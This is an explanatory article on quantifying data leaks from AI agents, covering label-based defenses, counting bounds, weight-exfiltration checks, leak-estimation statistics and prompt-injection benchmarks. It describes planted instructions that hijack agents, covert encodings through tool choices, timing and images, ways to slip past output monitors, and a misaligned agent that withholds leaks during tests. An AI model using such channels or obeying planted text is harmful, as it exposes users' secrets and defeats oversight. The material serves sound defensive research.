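Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it does next is labeled untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting such text in a variable, a named container that the planning model can refer to without seeing its contents. Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planning model calls the mail tool, which stores the emails in a variable. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to write a summary into another variable. It then passes that variable's name to the messaging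 tool, and the surrounding program fills in the text. A planted instruction in one of the emails might distort the summary, but it cannot change the recipient because the planning model never sees the instruction.

Some tasks require the planning model to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can make the second model answer in a fixed format and then adds the format to the label. Costa and colleagues rank formats by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy might let a true-or-false answer about an untrusted email affect an action, but not let free text do so, because a true-or-false answer gives the email at most 1 bit of influence. Narrow formats limit leaks for the same reason. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated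 office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but more strictly than FIDES. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable if it accepts tighter limits on its later actions, whereas CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return during the task (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). A fixed plan works well if the steps are clear from the user's request. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that it is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep adjusting its plan to the results it sees. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict defenses of this kind lower the completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

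The strongest guarantee is noninterference, or zero flow, which means that what an outsider sees does not depend on the secret. Every row of the channel's table is then the same, so the column maxima add up to 1 and the leak is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It stops secret data from being copied directly to the wrong reader, but it doesn't block every inference from the agent's choices. If the agent opened the calendar before the mailbox only when a merger was coming, anyone who could see the order of its tool calls would learn about the merger. Costa and colleagues' model also excludes timing and the length of network packets. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially bar an agent that might have read confidential data from using any tool with publicly visible effects. Under noninterference, the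 office agent could no longer fetch a page or answer an invitation after reading its key.

Programming languages can enforce a stricter separation. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the contents of confidential files have a protected type. The agent's code may transform them but not send them anywhere, and the compiler enforces this rule before the code runs. The model that drives the agent never sees the contents. A separate, trusted model may read them, but its answers get the same protected type.

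All of these guarantees hold only if somebody has labeled the data correctly and written the right policy, and if approved recipients keep the data to themselves. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another label-based system, acknowledges that the system cannot control a recipient after delivery.

Kolluri and colleagues, who build on FIDES, also assume that the planning model is trustworthy. Their policy lets the agent send data out if the recipients may read it or if the decision to send it arose in a trusted context. This protects against malicious instructions in a stranger's email. But a misaligned agent that has read nothing untrusted is still in a trusted context, so the policy would let it send the data to anyone. The counting bound doesn't assume that the model is trustworthy.

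A label determines whether data may flow, but not how much of it does. The office agent's key and a yes-or-no answer about one digit of the key would have the same list of permitted readers. The ranked formats in FIDES partly solve this problem, but the policies that Costa and colleagues study check one action at a time, and 128 harmless-looking 1-bit answers are enough to leak the whole key. Costa and colleagues note that the system could keep a history and check that too.

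Labels are especially coarse for language models, because any token a model reads may slightly affect any token it writes. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that cautious labeling therefore marks nearly everything as tainted, and that zero flow is too strict a goal, so they estimate the amount of flow instead. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the probabilities of the model's next words shift. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent obeys. They estimate that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's own criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

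These figures help identify the passage that caused an action, but they aren't comparable with the office agent's 13 bits. Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their measure is an upper bound, but only for small changes around one text, whereas someone trying to steal a key wants to distinguish secrets that may be very different from each other.

### Checking text by recomputing it

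Lampson's customer could stop leaks through the bill by working out the correct sum. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to free text. The secret is a language model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training the model and may want to keep from rivals. The attacker controls a server that runs the model, and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to users. The developer cannot close this channel, because the service exists to send out text.

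A model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones, which gives the attacker many innocent-looking choices. But computers generate this randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted server that knows the seed can run the same model on the same prompt and work out which token should appear at each position. Rounding errors vary slightly from run to run, but in the experiments they left the next token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions.

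The counting bound then applies to each token. If the trusted server would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, an attacker who wants to escape detection can send at most

Σₜ log₂ Aₜ bits

If a 200-token note has only one acceptable token at 196 positions and two at each of the other four, the cap on the leak falls from 3,322 bits to 4.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues found that the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one. After such a long delay, the stolen model may no longer be worth much. The paper is inconsistent about the false alarm rate, giving it as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

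The result assumes that the attacker cannot leak data another way, such as through timing, and cannot tamper with the trusted server or its logs. If the trusted server checks only a sample of answers, the attacker must not be able to predict which ones it will check. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could raise the cap by choosing prompts that produce more undetermined positions.

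False alarms make the check harder to use. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about one false alarm every fifty notes of 200 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried a strict version that raised an alarm at the first token the earlier scheme classed as dangerous. It raised a false alarm in almost every series of 250 honest answers. Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. However, some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 answers.

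Whether such a slow leak matters depends on the size of the secret. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only about 4,300. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that slow rates may hinder the theft of weights but do not protect small secrets.

Recomputation would not protect the office agent's key even at a much lower rate. The check detects a server whose output differs from what the model would have written. A hijacked or misaligned model writes the leak itself, so a trusted server with the same emails, key and seed would produce the same text, and the check would pass. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the corresponding case, in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behavior.

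### Sound but often too loose

The counting bound is sound as long as the list of observations is complete. If the designer has overlooked a way for information to get out, the cap is wrong. A complete list ensures that the cap is never too low, but the cap may still be far higher than the actual leak.

A cap larger than the secret doesn't limit how much of the secret can leak. The office agent with a free-text note has a cap of 3,335 bits per task and a key of 128 bits, so it could leak the whole key or nothing without exceeding the cap.

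Even a small cap can be far above the average leak. A program that checks a password has two possible outputs, right and wrong, so its cap is 1 bit. For a random 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates an average leak of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The average reaches 1 bit only if the attacker tries a password that they think has a 50 percent chance of being right. Measured by min-entropy, the program leaks the full bit even when the password is random, but this only means that the attacker's chance of guessing the password doubles from one in 2⁶⁴ to one in 2⁶³.

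Like maximal leakage, the cap applies only to an average over the observations. In the rare case that the program answers "right", the attacker learns all 64 bits.

For agents, the largest source of slack is the assumption of a perfect sender. To leak the key in ten tasks, the office agent would have to obey the planted text every time, convert binary digits into page choices without a mistake, and remember where it had stopped. A current model might fail at any of these. A designer can't lower the cap to account for such failures, because the next model may not share them and only trials would show how often they occur.

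## How can a leak be measured by experiment?

An evaluator can measure a leak by giving an agent secrets, letting it try to send them out, and checking how much an outsider can recover. The result is a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, since a better attack might recover more. The counting bound is an upper bound, so the true maximum lies between the two.

### Planting secrets

A typical experiment goes as follows:

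1. The evaluator draws a secret at random from a fixed set and gives it to the agent.
2. Planted text or a direct instruction tells the agent to leak the secret in a certain code, while the defense works as it would in normal use.
3. A decoder, a program in the role of the outside accomplice, receives whatever an outsider could observe and guesses the secret.
4. The evaluator writes down the secret and the guess, then starts again with a fresh secret.

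Suppose the firm wants to know whether its office agent can leak one binary digit through its replies to calendar invitations. The planted text assigns yes to 1 and no to 0, and the agent sometimes gets this wrong. After 100 runs the results might look like this:

| Planted digit | Decoder guesses 0 | Decoder guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

The decoder is right 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for blind guessing. The mutual information between digit and guess is about 0.28 bits, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. The counting bound for a yes-or-no reply is 1 bit, so the agent's mistakes substantially reduce what the attacker learns.

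The decoder sees only the observations, so its guess can't contain more information about the secret than they do, and it can contain much less. A decoder that always guessed 0 would produce an estimate of zero bits, even though the agent's replies would be the same. A poor code also lowers the estimate. The planted text in this example uses only the calendar reply, not the choice of page or the time slot. The 0.28 bits therefore apply only to this encoder and decoder, and an evaluator has to name both when reporting the figure. It also helps to run the same pair with the defense switched off. If nothing gets through even then, the attack doesn't work and the test is no evidence about the defense.

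The number of candidate secrets also limits the result. With 16 candidates, a decoder can learn at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is enough to identify the one the evaluator chose. The estimate would be 4 bits even if the agent had sent out all 128 digits of every key. A result close to 4 bits is therefore only a lower bound and doesn't show that the leak is small.

To detect larger leaks, the evaluator can draw a fresh 128-bit key for each run and score each digit separately. If the digits are independent, the total information about the individual digits is at most the information about the whole key, so the total is still a lower bound on the leak.

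### Why small samples mislead

Chance can push an estimate above the true leak, so that it's no longer a lower bound. Suppose an agent leaks nothing, and there are 1,000 possible secrets and 1,000 possible guesses. After 100 runs, hardly any secret or guess has come up twice, so almost every secret appears to have its own guess. Calculating the mutual information from these raw frequencies gives more than 6 bits.

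In *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis*, Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025) trace the error to rare events that a small sample misses. The raw frequencies put the probability of those events at zero and overestimate the probability of the events that did occur.

The usual remedy is the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts the error that chance would produce on average. For a table with r rows and c columns, filled from N runs, the correction in bits is

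(r − 1)(c − 1) ÷ (2N ln 2)

For the calendar test, with a 2 by 2 table and 100 runs, the correction is 0.007 bits, which lowers the estimate from 0.278 to 0.271 bits. Without the correction, these small errors add up when an evaluator scores many digits. Over 128 digits, an agent that leaked nothing would seem to leak about 0.9 bits of its key.

The correction fails when the table is large and the runs are few. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table and 10,000 runs, the correction is 72 bits, but mutual information can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the corrected estimate is negative whatever the agent did. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would report no leak even if the agent gave away every secret. Reducing the correction to 0.1 bits would take about 7.2 million runs.

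Lee and colleagues point out that in security work, an estimate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, because it makes a vulnerable program look safe. They borrow a method from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. They use it to assign probabilities to the unseen combinations of secret and output before calculating the mutual information. On their test programs, the method needed few samples and tended to overestimate the leak. That makes it useful to a developer who wants to avoid false reassurance, but an estimate that tends to be too high can't show that an attacker has extracted a given amount.

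An evaluator can also test whether the data are compatible with no leak. *A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic) presents leakiEst, which calculates how large a leakage estimate chance alone would produce and compares the observed estimate with that figure. In one example, a program generated two random numbers from 1 to 10, showed the first and kept the second secret. With a weak random number generator, leakiEst found clear evidence of a leak after about 150 runs, and the corrected estimate was roughly 0.5 bits. With a stronger generator, the results stayed within the range for zero leakage.

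The same tool showed that a fix for a leak in electronic passports was inadequate. The chips took longer to reject a replayed message if it had originally been sent to the same passport, so a stranger with a radio reader could recognize a particular passport. Chothia and colleagues first added delays that made the average response times equal, but leakiEst still detected a small leak because the spread of the times differed. The leak disappeared only when the chip processed every message to the end before rejecting it. A firm that tried to hide its agent's timing by equalizing the averages could make the same mistake.

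When the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs is in the hundreds, reliable results may require tens of thousands of runs, according to Chothia and colleagues. With 16 candidate secrets and 8,192 possible observations, the office agent's full table would have 131,072 cells. A decoder that turns each observation into one of 16 guesses reduces the table to 256 cells, which is a practical reason to use one even though it may lose information.

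### Learning the attacker's best guess

Writing a decoder by hand requires knowing the code. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) instead uses machine learning to infer the code from examples, training on some of the recorded runs and testing on the rest. One of its methods, nearest neighbor, finds the training observation most similar to each test observation and guesses the secret that produced it. The success rate on the test runs gives an estimate of the min-entropy leakage.

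With enough data, the program's success rate approaches that of the best possible attacker. The amount needed depends on the system. In a simulation with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting frequencies took 35,016 examples to get close to the true value, while nearest neighbor took 333. Nearest neighbor needed fewer because similar outputs usually came from the same secret, as they often do with timing or radio signals.

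Without such a pattern, nearest neighbor saves few or no examples compared with counting. For a randomly generated system with 100 secrets and 100 outputs, both methods needed 10,070 examples. In a system designed so that neighboring outputs came from different secrets, nearest neighbor needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. An agent's choice among 1,024 web pages may also lack a useful measure of similarity, because an attacker can assign pages to secrets in any order.

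Learned decoders also tend to underestimate leakage, which is safer for a lower bound, because an imperfect decoder usually does worse on new runs than the best attacker would. Counting frequencies can overestimate leakage by including coincidences in the sample. Cherubin and colleagues tested both methods on a privacy tool that adds noise to people's locations, where they could calculate the true leakage as 1.99 bits. leakiEst, which counts frequencies, estimated 2.59 bits, although it warned that the sample was too small. F-BLEAU, which uses a learned decoder, estimated 1.86 bits.

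A small success rate above chance still needs a statistical check. F-BLEAU also examined about 1,000 timings from the passports with added delays. For two of the four countries, leakiEst found no significant evidence of a leak, but a learned decoder was right 51 and 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Cherubin and colleagues regard this as proof that an attack exists. Yet 1,000 guesses made by coin flip would be at least 51 percent correct roughly a quarter of the time, so the 51 percent result is weak evidence. The 54 percent result is harder to attribute to luck. F-BLEAU doesn't calculate confidence intervals, which would have shown this difference.

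For long messages, where hardly any output occurs twice, researchers can estimate mutual information with a neural network. Cherubin and colleagues cite a well-known estimator of this kind by Belghazi and colleagues. The network T gives a score to a pair made up of a secret and an output. During training it learns to give high scores to pairs from the same run and low scores to pairs that the researchers have shuffled. The mutual information is then at least

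average of T over real pairs − ln (average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

in natural units, which convert to bits on division by ln 2. A better network raises this bound, but no network can raise it above the true value. That guarantee holds for exact averages, however, and an experiment has only samples.

### Limits on every estimator

No statistical method that has to work for every possible distribution of secrets and outputs can confirm a large leak from a small sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a reliable lower bound from such a method can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the required sample grows exponentially with the mutual information. A million runs could confirm about 20 bits at most, and confirming 128 bits would take roughly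 2¹²⁸ runs.

Planting secrets avoids this obstacle because the evaluator knows their distribution. Suppose a decoder recovers the office agent's entire 128-bit key in all ten independent runs, each with a fresh random key. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is at least 74 percent, which by Fano's inequality implies mutual information of at least about 94 bits. Ten runs are enough because guessing even one such key by luck is practically impossible.

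Showing that an agent doesn't leak is much harder. *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation* (2014) proves that, for programs that use no randomness, no estimator does significantly better than trying every input, which is impossible for a 128-bit key, unless the evaluator already knows a good deal about the distribution of outputs.

A failed attack gives no upper bound on the leak. For example, an agent might reveal its 128-bit key only if the key begins with a particular string of 40 bits. A test with a million random keys would almost certainly miss this, because the agent would reveal only about one key in a trillion. Yet this behavior multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing a random key by 2⁸⁸, a min-entropy leakage of 88 bits. A misaligned agent could also choose not to leak during a test.

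No estimator is best for all systems. Cherubin and colleagues derive this from the No Free Lunch theorem, a machine learning result implying that any method that does better on some systems does worse on others. They recommend trying several estimators on the same data.

### Testing a monitor on outgoing messages

Metere ran such an experiment on a monitor that checks and rewrites what an agent sends. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that builds the monitor, so the defense and the attacks come from the same source.

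The test suite contains 15 encoders, each with a matching decoder. The encoders hide data in text, message timing, images and sound. They are ordinary programs that follow their instructions exactly, so the experiment measures how much a competent sender can leak past the monitor, not how well a language model could hide a secret by itself.

For each text channel, Metere ran 20 trials, each with a new random string of digits. Metere compared every digit sent with the digit recovered at the same position and put all the pairs into one 2 by 2 table. Metere then calculated the mutual information from the table with the Miller-Madow correction and set negative results to zero. The capacity reduction is 1 minus this figure, so 100 percent means that the decoder's output contained no measurable information about the digits.

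Calculating the capacity from the decoder's accuracy would have been simpler, but a closed channel would almost always appear to leak, because a finite test rarely produces an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. For example, a decoder that happened to be right 48 percent of the time would seem to have received about 0.001 bits per digit.

The monitor has ten stages for text. By default, only the stages that are unlikely to damage legitimate messages can change or block them. The others only record what they would have done. Metere also tested the monitor with every stage able to change or block messages.

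| Type of text channel | Reduction by default | Reduction with every stage enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters and ordering (five channels) | 100% | 100% |
| Visible formatting, wording and encoded blocks (four channels) | 0% | 100% |
| Timing | Not listed | 100% |
| Mean | 60.2% | 100% |

The mean of 60.2 percent is a poor guide to how well the default setting protects data, because an attacker needs only one open channel and four channels let everything through. The monitor flagged the messages on those four in every trial, which would help a firm that reads its logs, but the data had already gone out. The mean is also hard to check because it covers eleven channels, but Metere lists default results for only nine, which average about 56 percent.

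When every stage was enforcing, the measured leak was zero for 14 of the 15 encoders across text, images and sound, including all the text ones. The remaining encoder used the average brightness of images, which the monitor can limit but not block. A separate test ran 40 trials of each of four ways to hide data in wording. Almost every digit got through without the defense and none did with it, which confirms that those encoders worked and that the defense stopped them.

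The image tests show how much a measured leak of zero can depend on the choice of encoder. Metere tried a weaker setting of the image filter against two encoders that hid data in the fine detail of an image's colors. The first encoder's decoder did no better than chance, but the second encoder used slightly coarser detail, and its decoder recovered every digit. The default image filter stopped both, but Metere acknowledges that an attacker who moved to still coarser detail could "recover everything". The zero measured for this type of channel therefore applies only to the two hiding places tested.

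Pooling the digits can also hide a leak. Suppose a defense reliably flipped every second digit. Half of the recovered digits would match the originals, so the pooled table would show zero bits, but an attacker who noticed the pattern could still recover the whole secret. A separate table for each position would reveal the leak, but each table would contain only 20 trials.

Twenty trials are also too few to find rare failures. If the monitor let one message in 1,000 through unchanged, 20 trials would miss this failure 98 percent of the time. An attacker with a hijacked agent could keep sending messages until one got through.

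### Measuring inside the model

Planted secrets and decoders require only the ability to run the agent. Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University developed Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which instead measures influence inside the language model. GIF, which they used in their hiring agent example, scores the effect of a chosen passage on one output token at a time.

GIF uses the model's derivatives to find a set of sensitivities λᵢ, one for each independent direction in which the numbers that represent the passage can change. If τ is the variance of the small random changes to those numbers, the score in bits is

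GIF = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

A passage scores 0 bits if changing it has no effect on the next token, because its sensitivities are then zero. Štorek and colleagues construct a simplified channel with Gaussian noise to behave like the model when the changes are tiny, and the formula gives the exact mutual information for that channel.

Štorek and colleagues call the method "locally sound", meaning that the true mutual information between the random change and the next token is at most the GIF score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The guarantee applies to one prompt, one passage and one output token, and it assumes that the model responds smoothly near that prompt. It doesn't give an upper limit for a change of any particular size. The computer-checked proof certifies the mathematics under these assumptions, and they note that it doesn't verify any deployed model.

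A low GIF score doesn't rule out a large leak when the secrets differ widely. Suppose a model answers yes with a probability of 99.9 percent if a merger is coming and 0.1 percent if not. If both cases are equally likely, the reply leaks about 0.99 bits. But a small change to the prompt barely affects the probabilities when the model is almost certain of its answer. For a choice between two words, the sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. That is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and only 0.001 when p is 99.9 percent. The GIF score could therefore be close to zero even though the reply reveals almost the whole secret.

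In practice, GIF's users also have to accept an approximation, because calculating the exact sensitivities would take thousands of passes through a large model. Štorek and colleagues instead estimate the sum of the sensitivities from a few random probes. They tested the estimates against exact values for 150 output tokens on a small model. Even at the setting that used the most computation, the scores had a relative error of 36 percent. The order of the scores was much more reliable, with a correlation with the exact order of 0.96 at the setting that used the least computation and 0.99 at the one that used the most, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

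Štorek and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank passages. They tested six models with publicly available weights on two sets of prompt injection tasks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, a set of web tasks in which an agent may disclose private information. For each run, they calculated the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that came from the planted instructions or the private data. A run with a successful injection had a higher share than a harmless run about 91 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 92 percent on MSB. The method was weaker at detecting disclosures of private information, where the figure was 75 percent and chance would give 50.

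GIF needs access to a model's internal numbers, which developers of closed models don't provide. Štorek and colleagues therefore tried calculating the scores with a small substitute model. They passed the highest-scoring passages to another language model, which decided whether each action broke the rules. When the substitute was 200 times smaller than the agent's own model and from a different family, the accuracy of these decisions changed by less than one percentage point. GIF can therefore be used as an alarm with much less computation. But scores from a substitute measure how the substitute responds to the text, so they can't be used as a count of the bits that the agent's own model leaked.

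## What do bits show that pass/fail attack tests do not?

Most evaluators of AI agents report an attack success rate and never estimate leaked bits. The rate is easy to understand, but two reasonable ways of converting the same rate into bits can give results that differ by more than 100 bits.

### How pass/fail tests work

Many current tests build on a design introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 test cases. The first version had 629 cases in all, and the set has since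 grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case, the agent works on the user's task and finds the attacker's instructions in an email, file or web page. A short program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker reached the goal, for instance whether an email with the code went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker reached the goal, was below 25 percent for the best-performing agents in 2024. Success rates varied widely across environments and goals. Against GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack environment, while one of the travel goals was never reached.

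*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with AgentDojo's attack goals, but it used plainer attacks. It ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on AgentDojo and gave the attacker three tries at each place where planted text could appear. At least one try succeeded in only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of places, depending on the model. Each attack was a bare instruction, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had put theirs in a message that called the task important and addressed the model by name. The low rates don't prove that newer models are better at resisting the same attack. Gong and colleagues then wrote attacks that asked for something close to what the user wanted, such as the right payment on the wrong day. These succeeded in 7.5 to 32.4 percent of places, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.3 to 32.4 percent. The comparison is inexact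 because the two sets of attacks had different success checks, but it shows how much a low rate can depend on the choice of attacks.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, score leaks of secrets separately from other failures. In their confidentiality test, the model receives records from two customers but may use only one customer's. The other customer's record contains a canary, a unique string whose only purpose is to make a leak easy to spot, and a planted comment tells the model to reveal it. The attack succeeds if the canary appears in the answer. Alpay and Alpay tried two small models with five defenses and with none. There were 576 runs in total, half of them harmless versions of the same tasks. Only 16 runs per defense were attacks on a secret:

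- With no defense, the canary leaked in 3 of 16 runs.
- When markers around the untrusted text told the model to treat it as data, the canary leaked in 9 of 16.
- When a program removed the forbidden record before the model could read it, the canary never leaked.

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly applied pass/fail scoring to leaks that happen without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the exercise. Three agents each did 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, ten times on each institute's test system, for a total of 720 runs. The institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each job, some for correct work and some for safe data handling, and a fourth model judged the records of the runs.

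The agents met between 80 and 100 percent of the individual safety criteria, depending on the agent, the set of jobs and the test system. But only 15.0 to 58.3 percent of runs met every criterion for both safety and correctness. In all of Singapore's runs of a job about a delayed delivery, two of the three agents did all the work correctly but failed at least one safety criterion.

### Converting a success rate into bits

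If success means obtaining the whole secret, the success rate is the attacker's expected gain under one particular gain function, the all-or-nothing one behind min-entropy leakage. The leakage compares it with the chance of a blind guess:

leakage = log₂ (success rate ÷ chance of a blind guess)

Suppose a defense leaks a random 128-bit key in 1 percent of runs and reveals nothing in the rest. A blind guess succeeds one time in 2¹²⁸, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.01 × 2¹²⁸), or 121.4 bits. The mutual information is the average leaked per run, 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 bits.

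The 1.28 bits are the average loss per run over many runs, and no single run leaks that amount. A firm that ran the agent 100 times, with a new key each time, would lose about one key, or 128 bits in total.

The 121.4 bits measure how much the attacker's chance improves, from one in 2¹²⁸ to one in 100, which leaves only 6.6 bits protecting the key. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses a similar measure for the extraction of training text from language models. A text has b bits of protection if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to extract it. An attacker who succeeds in 1 percent of independent runs needs 100 runs on average, which is about 2 to the power 6.6.

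The 121.4-bit figure is more useful when one stolen key could do serious damage, because the attacker has a one in 100 chance of holding the whole key after the first run. Mutual information is better for a firm with thousands of secrets, each of the same small value.

Evaluators who convert a success rate into min-entropy leakage should still report the rate, because a large improvement in a defense can look small in bits. A defense that made an attacker 10,000 times less likely to get the key in a single run would lower the leakage by only 13.3 bits.

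The same success rate also means different things for different secrets. In the table, the attacker learns the secret in 1 percent of runs and guesses blindly in the others.

| Secret | Chance of a blind guess | Chance after the attack | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1% | 1.28 bits | 121.4 bits |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.13 bits | 6.7 bits |
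| Whether a merger is planned (even odds) | 50% | 50.5% | 0.01 bits | 0.014 bits |

For a yes-or-no secret, a test that counted correct guesses would give a success rate of about 50 percent even if the agent leaked nothing. Alpay and Alpay guard against a similar mistake by subtracting the rate at which forbidden output appears in harmless versions of their tasks. It appeared in none of those 288 runs, so the correction made no difference.

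The two conversions, mutual information and min-entropy, give nearly the same result when an attack almost always works. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) put a four-digit password in a cloud file and planted instructions in an email to an agent that could read the file. Two versions of the Llama model sent the password to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts. If the password was random, the leak was about 13.2 bits by mutual information and 13.3 by min-entropy, out of a possible 13.3. The two measures differ more when leaks are rare, as they are under a good defense.

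A converted rate also applies only to the attackers in the test. Most tests average over a list of attacks, but a real attacker would use the best one. Suppose a test uses 100 planted texts, and one always obtains the key while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who knows which text works gets the key every time, so the leak is 128 bits by either measure.

Debenedetti and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting a case as failed if any of several attacks succeeds. Using the best of four attack phrasings for each case raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a much larger gap in a public contest. Only 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviors (35 percent)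 at least once.

### Leaks that pass the test

If a test counts only leaks of the complete secret, a defense that leaks 100 of a key's 128 bits passes with an attack success rate of zero. The remaining 28 bits leave 2²⁸ possible keys, or about 268 million. An attacker who has a file encrypted with the key and can try a million keys per second would find the right one in less than five minutes.

The harm from this leak depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. If the attacker can only check guesses on a login page that locks after ten failures, the chance of success is about one in 27 million. With 268 million guesses, the attacker always succeeds. A test for the complete key gives the same result in both cases. An evaluator can measure the difference with the k-tries gain function in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, which gives the attacker a gain of 1 if the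 secret is among k guesses.

Pass/fail tests also miss slow leaks. The office agent can leak at most 13 bits in one task, so if a test restarts it with a new key after each task, an outsider will almost never get the whole key. An agent that leaked 13 bits every time would get the same result as one that leaked nothing. In normal use, the key stays the same from task to task, and the leaking agent could reveal all of it in ten tasks.

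Some tests miss complete leaks because they look only for an exact copy of the secret. Evertz and colleagues count a leak only if the whole secret string appears in a message the attacker can see, so an agent that wrote the password backwards or spelled out its digits would pass. Evertz and colleagues call their measure a conservative lower bound. Alpay and Alpay define leakage in their theory as mutual information and warn that a canary's absence from the output doesn't prove it is zero, because the model may have paraphrased the secret.

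Goals with several parts cause a similar problem. The AgentDojo travel goal that never succeeded required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two, but they don't say which. The recorded rate of 0 percent may therefore include runs in which the agent leaked personal information.

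A stricter rule counts a run as a leak if even one stored item reaches a site that shouldn't have it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to test agents that look after passwords and personal records and receive phishing emails leading to fake login pages. All seven models tested leaked, even when nobody had asked them to log in anywhere. The rule catches partial leaks, but it counts a run that gives away one password the same as a run that gives away a password, a card number and a medical record. Evaluators who write a passing rule are choosing a gain function, though they usually don't call it that.

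### What zero successes prove

A series of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 300 failures and no successes, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, but can't rule out lower rates. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent limit is 3 divided by the number of attacks.

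| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the AgentSecBench defense that removed the forbidden record. If the 16 runs without a leak were the only evidence, the true leak rate could still be one run in six. The second row applies to one agent in the institutes' exercise, which handled data safely in all 60 runs of the six Singaporean jobs in Singapore's test system. In Korea's version of the same jobs, it failed in one of 60 runs, or 1.7 percent, well within the limit of 4.9 percent.

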